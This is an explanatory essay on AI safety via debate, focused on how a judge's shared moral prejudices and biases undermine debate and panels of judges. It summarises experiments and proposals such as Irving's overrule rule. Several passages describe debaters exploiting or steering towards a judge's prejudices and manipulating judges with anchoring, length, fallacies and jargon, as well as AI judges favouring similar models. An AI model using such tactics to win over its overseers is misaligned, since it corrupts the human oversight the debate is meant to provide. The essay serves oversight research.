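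Now suppose the judge is slightly less prejudiced, so that the right answer wins 55% of the time. Both debaters will now choose the right answer, and the judge's accuracy rises from 55% to 100%. Letting debaters choose their answers exaggerates whatever tendency the judge already has. This is a simple version of the amplifier Irving and Askell described, with a threshold at one half. Real debaters would not know the judge's tendencies so precisely, so the change would be less abrupt.

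Two debaters who each want to please the same prejudiced judge will independently choose the same answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that honest debaters would also agree, so a developer might mistake the prejudiced agreement for a sign that the answer is correct. Assigning the debaters different answers ensures that someone defends each one, but not that anyone challenges a prejudice that both answers contain.

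### Mistakes that models have in common

A debater who shares the judge's error might still have an opponent who doesn't. This is unlikely in self-play, because Alice and Bob are copies of one model. If Alice can't recognise a moral mistake, Bob probably can't either, although giving them different prompts may help a little.

How much a second model helps depends on how similar its weaknesses are to the first model's. Suppose Alice fails to recognise 40% of the judge's moral mistakes. If Bob is an exact copy of Alice, they both miss the same 40%. If he is a different model with the same failure rate but unrelated weaknesses, only 16% of the mistakes (0.4 × 0.4) are missed by both. If he is a different model that misses 70% of what Alice misses, that figure is 28% (0.4 × 0.7).

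Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, at least on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice tests and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong in the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In the second set, where questions usually had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

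Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. Compared with the researchers' ratings, the models tended to overrate or underrate the same applicants. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.75<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, but when one model misjudges an applicant, another may make the same mistake.

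Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right. The researchers therefore compared how often two models actually agree, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, with how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree, *c*<sub>exp</sub>:

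*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

For example, suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, they would both be right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, *κ* is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

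Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. They also found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as right on 71% of questions and a Llama model as right on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. The judges still favoured similar models after the researchers accounted for accuracy. An AI judge may therefore favour a debater that makes the same mistakes as the judge.

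Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues studied debates, though Goel and colleagues list debate as future work. An opponent rewarded for finding errors may notice one that it would have made itself if asked the question directly. The researchers also mostly tested factual knowledge and reasoning, where a model might go wrong because a wrong answer looks plausible. It doesn't follow that models share moral errors to the same extent.

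Even when models make the same errors, one of them often answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A developer who could identify that model would have a good opponent for the others. That model is hard to identify on a moral question without an answer key, and the same problem affects panels of judges built from a single model.

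### Moral biases shared with people

A debater can share a human judge's error only if models and people make similar errors. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the benefits of an action against a moral rule. The models were more altruistic than people on the first kind. On the second, they showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge people less harshly for letting harm happen than for causing equal harm.

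Suppose a health agency asks which of two more trials to run before approving a vaccine. An official with a strong omission bias may worry about the few people the vaccine could injure and give too little thought to the many who will die waiting for it. Both trials would delay approval, so neither debater would gain by mentioning the delay. If the debaters share the official's bias, paying them to object may not help much. Whether the official is mistaken is an ethical question, since many philosophers think that killing someone is worse than letting them die.

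In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas. The models' advice could change when the researchers reworded a question so that "yes" and "no" referred to the opposite actions. People didn't show this bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. A human judge might therefore notice it in a debater, but she is less likely to notice an omission bias that she shares.

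Other evidence suggests that models do not all have the same moral biases. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models ethical dilemmas about people who differed in characteristics such as race or sex. Every model was biased, but the groups favoured varied with the model and the dilemma. A second model might therefore object to a bias that the first one shares with the judge.

Small changes in a question can also produce apparent biases. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that some earlier claims about models' moral judgments didn't hold up. A developer who asks a model about slavery with only one wording may learn little about what it would say in a debate.

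### What models say about animals

Tests of attitudes to animals help to distinguish knowing an objection from accepting it. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write speciesist statements, which treat animals as less important because of their species. After review, they kept 1,003, including one in which someone praises a new pigskin jacket. They asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong.

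Their moral judgments largely followed Western custom. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur but only 28% of those about meat. In another test, four models were asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. On average, the models went along with the sentence 59% of the time when the animals were pigs, cows or chickens, but they refused 95% of the time when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins.

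In the earlier example of the school district choosing between two pork suppliers, these results suggest that, if pigs matter morally, many AI debaters would share the judge's error but know the objection to it. Jotautaitė and colleagues similarly conclude that the models can recognise speciesism but don't morally disapprove of it. Rewarding debaters could then be effective, because a debater could explain why someone might think eating pork is wrong without believing it.

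The comparison with people was mixed. On a questionnaire scored from 1 (least speciesist) to 7 (most), Americans averaged about 3.6 and the models between 1.8 and 3.3. The models also showed no preference between a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities, while people preferred the human. But when the models had to choose between saving one person and saving up to 100 dogs or pigs, they nearly always saved the person, and did so more consistently than people did. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models may care about mental capacity more than species.

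More capable models didn't consistently condemn more of the statements. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21%. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may differ.

A debater in the pork debate also has to think of the objection without being asked about speciesism. *MANTA*, a test described in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), comes closer to testing this. It gives models ordinary requests that happen to affect animals, and checks whether they mention animal welfare on their own. It then challenges them three times to see whether they keep to what they said. But none of these tests includes an opponent, or a judge whose vote the model could lose by objecting.

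### Telling the two kinds of debater apart

A developer could use the method of Carro and colleagues to test whether a debater exploits the judge's view or shares it. She would first ask the model a moral question directly, then describe the judge and ask the model to choose a side to defend. If it changes its answer to suit the judge, it is exploiting the judge's view. If it gives the judge's answer both times, it may share the judge's error, or the judge may be right.

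She could then ask the model for the strongest objections to the judge's view. If it can state a good one, it is worth rewarding the model for objecting, whatever its own answer is. Otherwise, she probably needs a different model or a human critic. She would have to be able to recognise a good objection, though, and the test would miss any that neither she nor any model has thought of.

Models' moral views may also be too unstable to classify. Carro and colleagues reworded their 300 questions and had to drop the 155 on which at least one of the four models changed its answer. A debater might therefore share a judge's prejudice under one wording and exploit it under another.

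Training could also turn a debater who exploits a prejudice into one who shares it. Something similar happens to people. In a 2022 study summarised by the American Economic Association, Schwardmann and colleagues examined debating competitions whose organisers randomly assigned speakers to argue for or against a motion. Before the speakers knew their side, both groups were equally likely to believe a factual claim that supported the motion. Fifteen minutes into their preparation, those assigned to argue for the motion had become more convinced that the claim was true.

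AI debaters may not persuade themselves in this way. But debate training changes the same model that the developer will later ask for advice. If training rewards thousands of arguments that take a prejudice for granted, the model may start to take it for granted outside debates too. A developer who tested the model only after training would then conclude that it had always shared the prejudice. She could check by keeping a copy from before training and asking both versions the same questions.

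## Whether debate or a panel corrects judges who start out wrong

A judge may drop a prejudice after hearing two sides, even if neither debater tries to correct it. If she doesn't, other judges may outvote her. Researchers have tested both possibilities on people and AI models that began with mistaken beliefs about facts, such as how well masks work. In every debate, one side defended the true answer and so stood to gain from correcting the judge, as Alice does when the investor distrusts Northerners. If debate often fails to correct judges even then, it is unlikely to do better when neither debater has a reason to correct them.

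### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics. Each judged several claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In another 448, the judge heard a single consultant instead.

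Both groups judged slightly more than 60% of claims correctly before hearing any arguments. One mistake a firm believer in masks might make is to reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). Sceptics and judges with mainstream views each gained about seven percentage points from debate, which is good evidence that debate can help people with strong opinions. But a judge's accuracy can improve because she corrects her mistakes or because she avoids new ones, and the results for mainstream judges show which of these the opposing debater helped with. The percentages in the table are shares of all mainstream judges' sessions, and the top row is calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

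| Mainstream judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, right at the end | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Right at first, wrong at the end | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did. Debate did better overall because it misled fewer of the judges who started out right.

When a consultant contradicted a mainstream judge, the judge changed her mind in 77.5% of sessions if she had been wrong and 60.5% if she had been right. In debates, only about 43% of mistaken mainstream judges and about 13% of correct ones changed their minds. Having an opponent therefore made these judges harder to persuade, especially of falsehoods. That helps a lot when a judge is usually right, but it makes a judge whose prejudice has already given her the wrong answer less likely to correct it.

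Confident judges were also harder to correct. Among mistaken judges whose confidence was 40% or less, 61.5% changed their minds after a debate, compared with 33.3% of those above 70%. After a consultancy, 41.9% of judges this confident changed their minds, though the difference could be due to chance. People who take a moral view for granted are probably more like the confident judges, because they have never had cause to doubt it.

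Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about the beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't, so the debaters' knowledge apparently did no harm. But nobody had trained the debaters to win, and in the debates with human judges they mostly pointed to conflicting evidence and rarely appealed to emotion. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

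### Judges who know little about the subject

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger experiment by Maria Victoria Carro's team, whose debaters had switched sides to suit a vindictive judge. The team wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe the false statement that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The policy actually restricted an existing market.

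Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. They had no information about what the judge believed. The 507 human judges were divided among five versions of the experiment, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

In the version where a lone judge answered the same question before and after hearing a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.028). But there were only two answers to choose from, so accuracy would also have risen, to about 50%, if every judge had simply guessed the second time. The debate seems to have weakened these judges' false beliefs more than it convinced them of the right answer.

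A judge corrected by a debate might also apply what she learned to related questions. That would matter a lot for a moral prejudice, which can affect thousands of decisions that nobody has time to debate. To test this, Carro's team had another group of judges hear a debate about one statement and then answer a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as the judges who answered the original question. The team concludes that the benefit seems to carry over, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have been guessing.

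### AI judges who dig in

AI judges gave less consistent results. When the models kept their own beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop may be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

The researchers then told models to judge as if they held a true or a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often the models assigned a false belief were right.

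| Judge with a false belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

When the judges started from a false belief, debate made Gemini more accurate and the other two, including Claude, less accurate. But when Claude started from a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%, so debate reinforced whatever Claude already believed. Consultancy moved Claude away from its starting belief. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when that belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when it was true.

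People can react to two-sided arguments in the same way. In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing, and both said afterwards that they held their original view more strongly. A debate always gives the judge a well-made argument for what she already thinks, which she wouldn't get from a lone consultant who disagreed with her.

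Claude may have just been playing a role, though. Its instructions were to answer authentically from the assigned standpoint, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. The researchers admit that a model could find these instructions contradictory.

Carro's team suggests that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks, and less when she has to give up a belief. Other experiments fit this explanation. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their mathematics experiment, letting Alice answer Bob's critique brought the judge's accuracy nearly back to the level the stronger judge had reached without that reply. The weak judge couldn't solve the problems alone, and Alice's reply worked through some of the steps.

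In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that how much debate helps depends on how the judge uses the critic's objections. Replacing consultancy with debate cut one AI judge's error rate by 7.4 percentage points but another's by only 1.2. The first judge used the critic's objection to decide what to check, while the second treated the critic as another source to defer to, and 92% of its verdicts stayed the same.

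An objection to the investor's acceptance of slavery would give him nothing of this sort to check, because he already knows that the people on the plantation are enslaved.

### Judges who trust the machine

A judge may also start out wrong because she trusts the AI system she is meant to supervise. Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could talk to an AI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model answered three of every four questions correctly.

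Half the participants first read an argument for each of the two possible answers, and they were then less inclined to follow the AI model. On average, talking to it multiplied the odds that they gave its answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the other participants. They were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Over all questions, they were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the model alone.

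The researchers then tried giving people more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each and asked for about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the AI model's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of points to check that the same model had written. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

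This weakens the hope, raised in the discussion of UK AISI's proposals, that more time would improve human judgments. A person who already thinks she has the right answer may spend the time finding support for it. However, the freelancers weren't experts, and none of them heard a debate, in which a good opponent might have told them where to look.

### When one debater manipulates the judge

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests judges who have no particular view at the start. Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University had AI models debate four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, using one of four methods:

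- repeating information from the opening so that it dominates what follows (anchoring)
- making the speeches longer
- adding logical fallacies
- using professional-sounding jargon

They left the other side's words unchanged. This produced 64 manipulated debates to compare with four originals. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

Manipulation moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The true effect probably lies between 2.9 and 14.2 points. Estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few participants to confirm that any one method works. The researchers used only manipulations that had changed the mind of at least one of six AI judges, so a random selection might have had less effect.

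Speaking order made a larger difference than any of the tricks. Participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. A developer can cancel out this effect by holding each debate in both orders. A judge's prejudice is harder to cancel out, because nobody can repeat the debate with the prejudice removed.

Only 88 participants (30%, according to the researchers) correctly identified the manipulated side. Of these, 48% sided with it, compared with 63% of the other participants. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or they may have been more careful readers. Liu and colleagues also found that participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Judges might therefore do better if asked to concentrate on such evidence, but the investor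 could not use it to decide whether slavery is wrong.

The 8.6 points are the gain from manipulation against an opponent who does nothing about it. The opponent's speeches were fixed, so the opponent couldn't point out the trick or use it too. The experiment therefore covers only one square of the earlier table of moves, where one debater makes an appeal and the other sticks to the evidence. The appeal gained 15 points there, but even a gain of 8.6 would be enough for a debater to learn to prefer it.

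### What a panel adds, and what it multiplies

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask several and take the majority's verdict. The mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. Suppose that each of seven judges is right with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent, so that one judge's error tells us nothing about whether the others will err too. The probability that at least four of them are right is

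C(7,4)*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup> + C(7,5)*p*<sup>5</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + C(7,6)*p*<sup>6</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>7</sup>,

where C(7,4) = 35 is the number of ways to choose which four judges are right, and so on. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%.

But by the same formula, a majority is less accurate than a single judge when the judges are usually wrong. If each of the seven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 2% of the time. A panel therefore amplifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong, as Irving and Askell suspected debate does.

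Judges who are right 60% of the time on average can still share a prejudice that makes them usually wrong on some questions. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a shared prejudice favors the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy is 60%, so a developer who looks only at the average might think she is safe.

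| | One judge | Panel of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without the prejudice | 70% | 87% |
| Questions with the prejudice | 30% | 13% |
| **All questions** | **60%** | **69%** |

The panel does better than a single judge on most questions, but it is right less than half as often on questions that involve the prejudice, where the judges most need correcting. A very large panel would be right on nearly 75% of all questions but on almost none of those that involve the prejudice.

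The correlation between the judges' errors may not reveal the problem. It is 0 when their mistakes are independent and 1 when they always make the same ones. In this example it is only 0.125, which a developer could easily take for near-independence.

When the correlation is high, adding judges achieves little even on ordinary questions. According to a formula in *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small AI models as judges, if each of *K* judges errs with probability *ε* and their mistakes have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the panel's error rate is

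*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

By this measure, seven judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise that number above two. In the experiment, the best single judge marked 89.55% of answers correctly. The most accurate of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best models reached 89.61%. One would expect such a small gain if models from different companies tend to make the same errors.

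### When agreement is a bad sign

In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, the accused went free if the judges voted unanimously to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that the reasoning behind this rule applies wherever people judge collectively and someone might capture them all. A shared prejudice has a similar effect, because it moves every judge in the same direction.

Suppose that on 95% of questions, each of seven judges has an independent 90% chance of being right. On the other 5%, a shared prejudice makes them all wrong. The judges will be unanimous on about half of all questions, and about 10% of those verdicts will be wrong. When they disagree, the majority will be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. So nearly all of the panel's wrong verdicts will be unanimous.

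A developer couldn't simply reverse unanimous verdicts, since 90% of them are right in this example. But she could send some of them to people outside the panel, instead of reviewing only the close votes. She would still have to find outsiders who don't share the prejudice.

### Juries for AI debate

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and they propose varied juries to reduce the risk. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve an error most jurors share.

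Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to know how judges perform on the worst claims a debater could lead them to, as well as on average. In the example of the seven judges, the prejudice affected a quarter of questions. If debaters learned to steer debates so that it affected 60% of them, replacing a single judge with the panel would lower accuracy from 46% to 43%, even though the judges would be no more prejudiced than before.

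The experiments by Carro's team offer early evidence on several questions that Voudouris and colleagues leave open, including whether jurors should discuss the case and whether confident jurors should have more say. For human judges, the team used individual verdicts to calculate how groups would have voted. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest post-debate accuracy of any of the methods.

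Weighting judges by their confidence worked because more confident judges were right more often. After the debates, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. But on a question about slavery in Georgia in 1850, the most confident judges might have been the planters, and the same weighting would have given their prejudice more influence.

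Other participants discussed the debate in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after. When people held a discussion with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that may be due to chance.

### Discussion among AI judges

The AI panels had three or seven members. The researchers gave some members a true belief and the others a false one, so that either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others drew on five models from three companies, and each member had a different demographic profile.

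Discussion raised the accuracy of varied seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. In uniform panels of the same size, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. Forcing three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Much of that loss occurred in panels where most members had started with the true belief.

The judges tended to conform. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree, these figures were 54% and 5%. In the uniform seven-member panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Those who started with the true belief switched 16.5% of the time, and those who started with the false belief 8.6% of the time. In varied panels the pattern reversed, and the figures were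 11.1% and 27.8%.

This is encouraging for varied panels, but Carro's team calls the results preliminary. The judges in varied panels differed in both model and demographic profile, so we can't tell which difference helped. The researchers also didn't test voting in varied panels. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't reliably improve results in any condition.

More important for moral blind spots, every AI panel included at least one judge with the true belief, who could try to persuade the others. Seven judges who all take slavery for granted would have no such dissenter and might never raise the subject.

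### Who sits on the panel

A developer could try to include judges who don't share the prejudice. In the plantation debate, she might add people who had been enslaved. This could help even before they vote, because debaters who know the panel is mixed may argue differently.

Suppose the investor's distrust of Northerners is common but not universal. An appeal to it raises a debater's chance of winning each prejudiced judge's vote from 50% to 65%, and lowers the chance with each of the others from 50% to 35%. The reward is the share of votes. If four of seven judges are prejudiced, the appeal earns on average

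(4 × 65% + 3 × 35%) / 7 ≈ 52%

of the votes, so it still pays. If only three are prejudiced, it earns about 48%, and the debater does better to leave it out. If the unprejudiced judges are merely unmoved by the appeal, instead of put off by it, a single prejudiced judge is enough to make it worthwhile.

The way the developer combines the votes also matters. If the reward depends only on winning the majority, a debater can ignore three of seven judges and concentrate on the other four. A minority of judges who see what the others missed may then have no influence on the debate. If each vote earns a reward, the debater has some reason to address them.

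Even a perfect panel can't choose an answer it isn't offered. If the developer asked seven abolitionists which plantation the investor should buy, they would have to pick one or refuse to vote. Neither debater would gain by attacking slavery, even though this panel would welcome the argument.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies has both debaters appeal to the same moral prejudice. Their questions have known answers, which let the researchers measure accuracy. The debaters followed instructions and received no reward for winning, so we can't tell from the results what they would have learned to exploit if they had been trained to win. Kenton and colleagues did train their debaters, but on mathematics.

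An experimenter could use factual questions to study whether debaters stay silent about an error in both their positions. For example, she could find judges who believe that supersonic airliners never carried passengers, and ask them which aircraft crashed near Paris in 2000. Alice would have to argue that it was an American prototype, and Bob that it was a European one. It was actually a Concorde carrying passengers. Neither debater would gain by mentioning this, and the experimenter could count how often one of them did. She could then train the debaters to win and see whether they mentioned it less often. For comparison, she could run the same debates with the true answer assigned to one side.

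A moral version could build on the résumé study that interested Irving and Askell. The judges would choose between two job shortlists, both containing only applicants with White-sounding names. The experimenter would know that the rejected applicants were just as well qualified, because she would have given them the same résumés under African American-sounding names. Alice and Bob would each defend one shortlist, and both could see the rejected applications.

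## Rules that would give someone a reason to object

Suppose an experimenter runs the study of job shortlists and neither Alice nor Bob mentions the rejected applicants. The experimenter could add a third AI system, Carol, whose only job is to criticise. Carol has no shortlist to defend, so she loses nothing by attacking both, just as Elizabeth Heyrick lost nothing by attacking both the loan and the grant. But Carol earns a reward only if someone accepts her criticism. If that person is the judge, Carol has the same reason as the debaters to say only what he is willing to hear.

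In the plantation debate, suppose Carol can make one objection. The investor accepts it 60% of the time if she says that a plantation floods and 5% of the time if she says that slavery is wrong, so she will talk about floods. She would prefer to object to slavery only if the developer rewarded that objection more than 12 times as much, and a developer who knew to do that would already know what the investor was missing. If the developer gives the higher reward for any moral objection, Carol will choose one that the investor accepts easily, such as that one of the sellers does business on Sundays.

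The economics of law enforcement offers a way to calculate when a critic will speak up. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study an AI system that answers questions and a second system, the auditor, that decides whether to challenge each answer. The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> for challenging a bad answer, loses *r*<sub>fp</sub> for challenging a good one, and pays *r*<sub>audit</sub> for every challenge. If *p* is the probability that the answer is good, a challenge pays on average when

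*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub> − *p*(*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>) > 0.

For example, if the auditor gains 10 points for a catch, loses 5 for a false alarm and loses 1 for every challenge, then a challenge is worthwhile only when *p* is below 60%. As the answers improve, the auditor has less to gain from looking for mistakes, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training. On programming problems, this cut hallucinations (plausible but wrong answers) by up to 52%.

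On a moral question, the auditor's reward depends on whether the judge considers the answer good. Even an auditor who is certain that slavery is wrong will stay silent if the investor would dismiss the challenge more than 60% of the time. Adjusting the rewards may not help, because in this method a person decides how valuable each outcome is, and that person may share the investor's view.

A critic is at least easy to add. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a single critique gave judges most of the benefit of a full debate, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. But the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The tasks were also code and logic puzzles, where judges can check an objection without changing their values.

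More critics won't solve the problem if they all have to please the same judge. The developer also has to let other answers win, base the reward on something other than the judge's decision, or let someone overrule the judge.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed a rule that lets a debater overrule the judge. His post for UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes a debate in which Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it isn't. Bob doesn't have to defend an answer of his own. In outline, the debate runs as follows:

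1. Alice and Bob receive the statement.
2. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he may overrule the judge. The set can include at most a fraction ε of all questions, counting common questions more heavily than rare ones.
3. Alice argues for the statement. Her argument depends on the judge's answers to smaller questions.
4. Whenever the debate reaches a question in Bob's set, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
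5. Alice wins if her statement still follows.

Suppose Alice's statement is false and the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob can choose exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct the judge's answers. Alice then has only true answers to work with, so her argument fails. Irving concludes that if both debaters could think without limit, Alice could win only when some argument for her statement holds up despite that many errors.

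Suppose the prejudiced investor is the judge, there are 1,000 equally likely questions, and ε is 2%, so Bob may overrule 20 of the investor's answers. Alice says that the investor should buy her plantation. Her argument depends on his answer to the question "May one person own another?", and he answers yes. In the standard game, Bob would have to change his mind. Under Irving's rule, Bob includes the question in his set and changes the answer to no, so Alice loses even though the investor still believes in slavery.

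Bob has a reason to do this because he wins if her statement fails. But the developer has to word the statement carefully. If Alice says only that her plantation would make more money than the one near the port, her argument doesn't depend on whether slavery is acceptable, so Bob gains nothing by changing the answer to that question.

Bob only has to notice that Alice can't win without the investor's answer. He doesn't need to know that slavery is wrong, so a debater who shares the judge's prejudice could still defeat an argument that relies on it. Rewarding sincere objections could not achieve this. But this works only if the debate puts the question to the judge. If everyone takes slavery so much for granted that nobody asks about it, Bob has no answer to change.

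Bob can overrule sound answers in the same way. Suppose Alice says that Parliament should pay the enslaved, and argues only that people are entitled to the fruits of their own labour. The judge agrees, Bob reverses the answer, and Alice loses although she is right. To win, she needs enough supporting answers to keep a majority after Bob's changes. Suppose her statement holds whenever most of the supporting answers are yes, and the judge says yes to all of them. With 39 answers she loses, because Bob can change 20 and leave her with 19. With 41, she keeps 21 and wins.

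Prejudices can have spare support too. The investor may believe that enslaved people are contented and couldn't look after themselves if freed, and that the Bible permits slavery. Suppose his prejudice leads him to answer 60 of the 1,000 questions wrongly, and any one of these answers is enough to support Alice's statement. Bob can change 20, but Alice still has 40. If her argument needed all 60, Bob would have to change only one to defeat it.

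Raising ε to 6% would let Bob change all 60, but a true statement that depends on a majority of supporting answers would then need 121 of them instead of 41. A larger ε protects better against the judge's prejudices, but it also leaves more true statements that Alice can't establish.

### Which questions count

The limit on Bob's set depends on how often each question comes up, and Irving distinguishes two ways of measuring this. The developer could measure how often people ordinarily face the question, or how often trained debaters put it to the judge. These frequencies may be very different.

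Suppose the judge is wrong about ten of the 1,000 ordinary questions, all because of one prejudice. Together they make up 1% of the questions, which is within Bob's limit of 2%, so he can correct them all. But the debaters have learned to steer towards the prejudice, and each of the ten now makes up 5% of the questions in debates. If the developer measures ε against those questions, Bob can't correct any of the ten.

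Using ordinary questions gives Bob more power, perhaps too much. If only 15 of the 1,000 questions affect what the investor should buy, Bob can overrule the judge on all 15, so Alice can't win whatever she says.

Irving doesn't settle which measure to use. A developer can record what trained debaters ask, but she may not know which questions people would ordinarily face. In its research agenda, UK AISI writes that in the worst case a capable AI system controls where the remaining failures fall, whereas standard learning theory treats them as random.

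### Objections from Wei Dai and Roger Dearnaley

Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε in a comment on UK AISI's post. Irving suggested paying for better answers, but this gives a developer an idea of ε only if she also knows how often each question comes up, which he considers hard.

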